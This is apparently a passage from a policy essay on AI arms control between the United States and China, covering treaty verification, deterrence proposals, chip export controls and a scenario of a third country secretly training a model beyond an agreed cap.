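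Qaddafi and Assad had to consider whether they would lose power if they disarmed. An AI agreement would hardly expose Xi or an American president to overthrow, since both would keep their nuclear weapons. An agreement might even appeal to them, because a leader who thinks AI could escape human control has a personal reason to limit it. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with this, but he gave up nothing by making them. A ruler elsewhere might see more danger in complying, because AI can help a government watch and censor its people. Enforcers would therefore have to make clear that they wanted only to close one data center, not to weaken the ruler.

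Enforcers could not count on a change of government either. New leaders in South Africa and the Soviet Union made disarmament possible, but a new American president abandoned the Iran deal. China has no regular change of leader, while American policy could change every four years. Senate approval of an AI agreement would help only a little, since it did not stop Trump from leaving the INF Treaty. In a third country, a new government might reveal a hidden data center, as new governments in Libya and Syria revealed hidden weapons, but someone could have copied the model by then.

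### Whether an agreement is worth attempting

Supporters of a binding agreement, such as Scher and colleagues, argue that if Washington and Beijing both believed superintelligent AI could escape human control, neither would want to build it first, and each would mainly need to know that the other was not building it. The vetoes in their draft agreement would let either country stop a training run without proving a violation to anyone else.

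Neither government currently acts as if it believes that. In September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Supporters can fairly reply that governments change their minds, as Moscow did about on-site inspection. But that change came partly from Gorbachev's rise to power, which outsiders could not have arranged.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) is mainly about timing. It argues that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments and international organizations can design rules, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. That is a good reason to act early, but it also means that a government would have to control its own companies before it could keep a promise about AI.

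The usual objection to early rules is that they may limit the wrong thing. For example, better training methods could make a fixed cap on computation obsolete within two years. The objection is weaker for a chip register or an incident channel, which would be useful whatever the cap.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence. They expect a country to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain sole control of superintelligent AI. It might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually attack the rival's data centers. If every government expects this, none should race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers'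 situation.

An advantage of this approach is that it requires no signed agreement. But a government would still have to know what its rival was training, so deterrence would need much of the same monitoring as a treaty. The rival would also need assurance that it would not be sabotaged if it held back. Sabotage may also fail. The 2025 strikes on Iran left its uranium unaccounted for, and a trained model is far easier to move than uranium. Sabotage is more believable as a last resort against a weak state than as a way to restrain China or the United States, either of which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

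Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, oppose any AI treaty. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which had no serious consequences, and the Soviet Union's record of cheating. They also argue that inspectors could not detect a violation, because the same model can help with legal work or with hacking, and nothing an inspector could count differs between the two uses. By their own account, an AI model largely wrote the section containing this argument. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and expertise as broadly as it can, and they cite estimates that the American advantage in these areas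 will last five to ten years.

Critics of an AI treaty are right that a treaty does little if nobody will enforce it, and that one relying on China's own reports would be worth very little. But the Soviet precedent supports strict inspection more than it supports having no treaty. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but made the cuts that Americans inspected under the INF Treaty. American law does not reliably hold the United States to its agreements either, as its exit from the Iran deal showed.

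Their objection to inspection applies mostly to rules about how people use AI. Inspectors could check a limit on chips without judging what anyone used a model for. The policy they prefer also depends on tracking chips, which they say works badly now. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organizations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If American officials learned to close these gaps, they would have solved part of the problem of verifying a treaty. Denying China chips can slow it down but can't persuade it to stop, because it gives China no reward for restraint.

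### A prohibited data center in a third country

Suppose the United States and China have adopted the training cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and a third country, whose main ally is China, has joined them. This country has no advanced chip industry but owns the equivalent of 40,000 H100 chips in declared data centers. It secretly moves 4,000 of them to an undeclared building to train a model above the cap.

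The building would use roughly 6 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized factory, so satellites might well miss it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice that 4,000 chips were missing from their registered locations. They might also hear from an informant, as the CIA did about Libya's centrifuges.

Enforcers would then have very little time. The table shows how much training the site could finish while enforcers followed procedures from other agreements, assuming that the chips average 40 percent of full speed.

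| What takes the time | Time | Training finished, as a multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing inspectors to a site after they land (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 36 hours | 0.2 |
| Reaching the cap | 7.3 days | 1 |
| Settling a dispute over access to a site (Iran deal) | 24 days | 3.3 |
| Restoring UN sanctions through snapback | 30 days | 4.1 |
| Waiting for the next update of the chip register (Scher and colleagues' draft) | 90 days | 12.3 |

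The country could train a model on roughly the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in 24 days, so most of these procedures would be too slow unless enforcers found the building before anyone switched on the chips.

American and Chinese officials could begin by showing the government their evidence in private. That would let it back down without public humiliation and, as in Libya, make confessing less risky. If Chinese officials took part, the government could not play one power against the other. But this is the first point at which China could block action, by disputing the evidence or warning its ally in time to move the chips. American intelligence agencies might also hesitate to show China how they had found the building.

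The first demand should be to switch off the chips within a day, because everything else can wait. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the building's power supply. They would then seal the chips, examine records of their use and look for copies of the unfinished model. A demand limited to one building would be easier to accept than one for access to every government computer.

If the country put the chips back in a declared data center, it could receive its normal supply of new ones, but nothing extra for having cheated. The United States could make this offer credible by approving the next delivery in advance and releasing it once inspectors confirmed that the chips were back.

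The obvious penalty would be to stop selling the country chips. Suppose the country had planned to double its stock every six months. A week into an embargo, it would have about 1,000 fewer chips than planned, a barely noticeable shortfall. After a year it would have 120,000 fewer, leaving it with a quarter of what it had expected. But the prohibited run would need only a week to reach the cap, and an embargo would not disable the chips the country already had. The threat of an embargo is therefore more useful for deterring a run than for stopping one. Some researchers have proposed chips that shut down unless the supplier regularly renews a license. These would work much faster than an embargo, but many governments would be reluctant to depend on chips that a foreign supplier could turn off.

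The United States could stop its own chip exports without other countries' approval. China could weaken the penalty by supplying Chinese chips, which would train the model more slowly, and it could veto UN sanctions. Snapback dealt with the veto in advance, but Resolution 2118 did not. An AI agreement could do so by requiring both countries to suspend chip deliveries to an accused state until both agreed to resume them. Even then, the United States would have to rely on China to stop Chinese companies from selling.

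The November export rule suggests Washington could make foreign data centers report who uses their chips. But Washington wrote that rule to keep China out. If it used the same reports to accuse a Chinese ally of breaking a joint agreement, Beijing might suspect the real aim was to take business from Chinese companies. Evidence from a shared register, with American and Chinese inspectors, would be harder for China to dismiss.

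If persuasion and an embargo both failed, the United States could attack the building. An attack in the first few days might still stop the training run. Once the model was finished and copied, destroying the chips would prevent only the next run. China would also be much less willing to accept an attack on its ally than a pause in chip deliveries.
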